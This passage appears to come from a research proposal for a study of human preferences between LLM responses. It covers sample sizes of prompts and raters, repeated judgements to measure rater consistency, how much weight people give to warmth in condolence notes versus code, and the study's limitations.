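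Having too few prompts is as harmful as having too few raters. With only 20 prompts per task, each would receive 95 judgements. If judgements on the same prompt also had an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the required number of judgements would be 5.7 times as large. The study should use at least as many prompts as raters, and its standard errors should account for correlation between judgements that share a prompt or a rater.

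Raters should judge some pairs again a few days later. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how similar people find two responses, shows how to do this by repeating pairs after a substantial delay with the order reversed, and by including some pairs of identical responses to catch inattentive raters. The repeats would show whether raters' choices are less consistent in one task than in another.

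If the same people prefer the warmer response more often in condolence notes than in code, and the same amount of warmth was added in both, neither the raters nor another quality that usually accompanies warmth can explain the difference. If all the weights are smaller in one task and people also make the same choice less often when asked again, noise is the better explanation. If the weights barely differ between tasks this different, the differences between existing datasets probably come mostly from their raters, instructions and responses.

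The study would have two weaknesses. Raters would need to know how to program to tell whether code is correct, so the results would apply only to programmers. They would also be judging answers to questions they hadn't asked, and someone who has just lost a friend may read a condolence note differently from someone paid to compare two. A second group could partly address this by judging responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, as participants in the memory study did. The qualities would still be varied at random, so comparing the groups would show whether the weights change when people need the answer.
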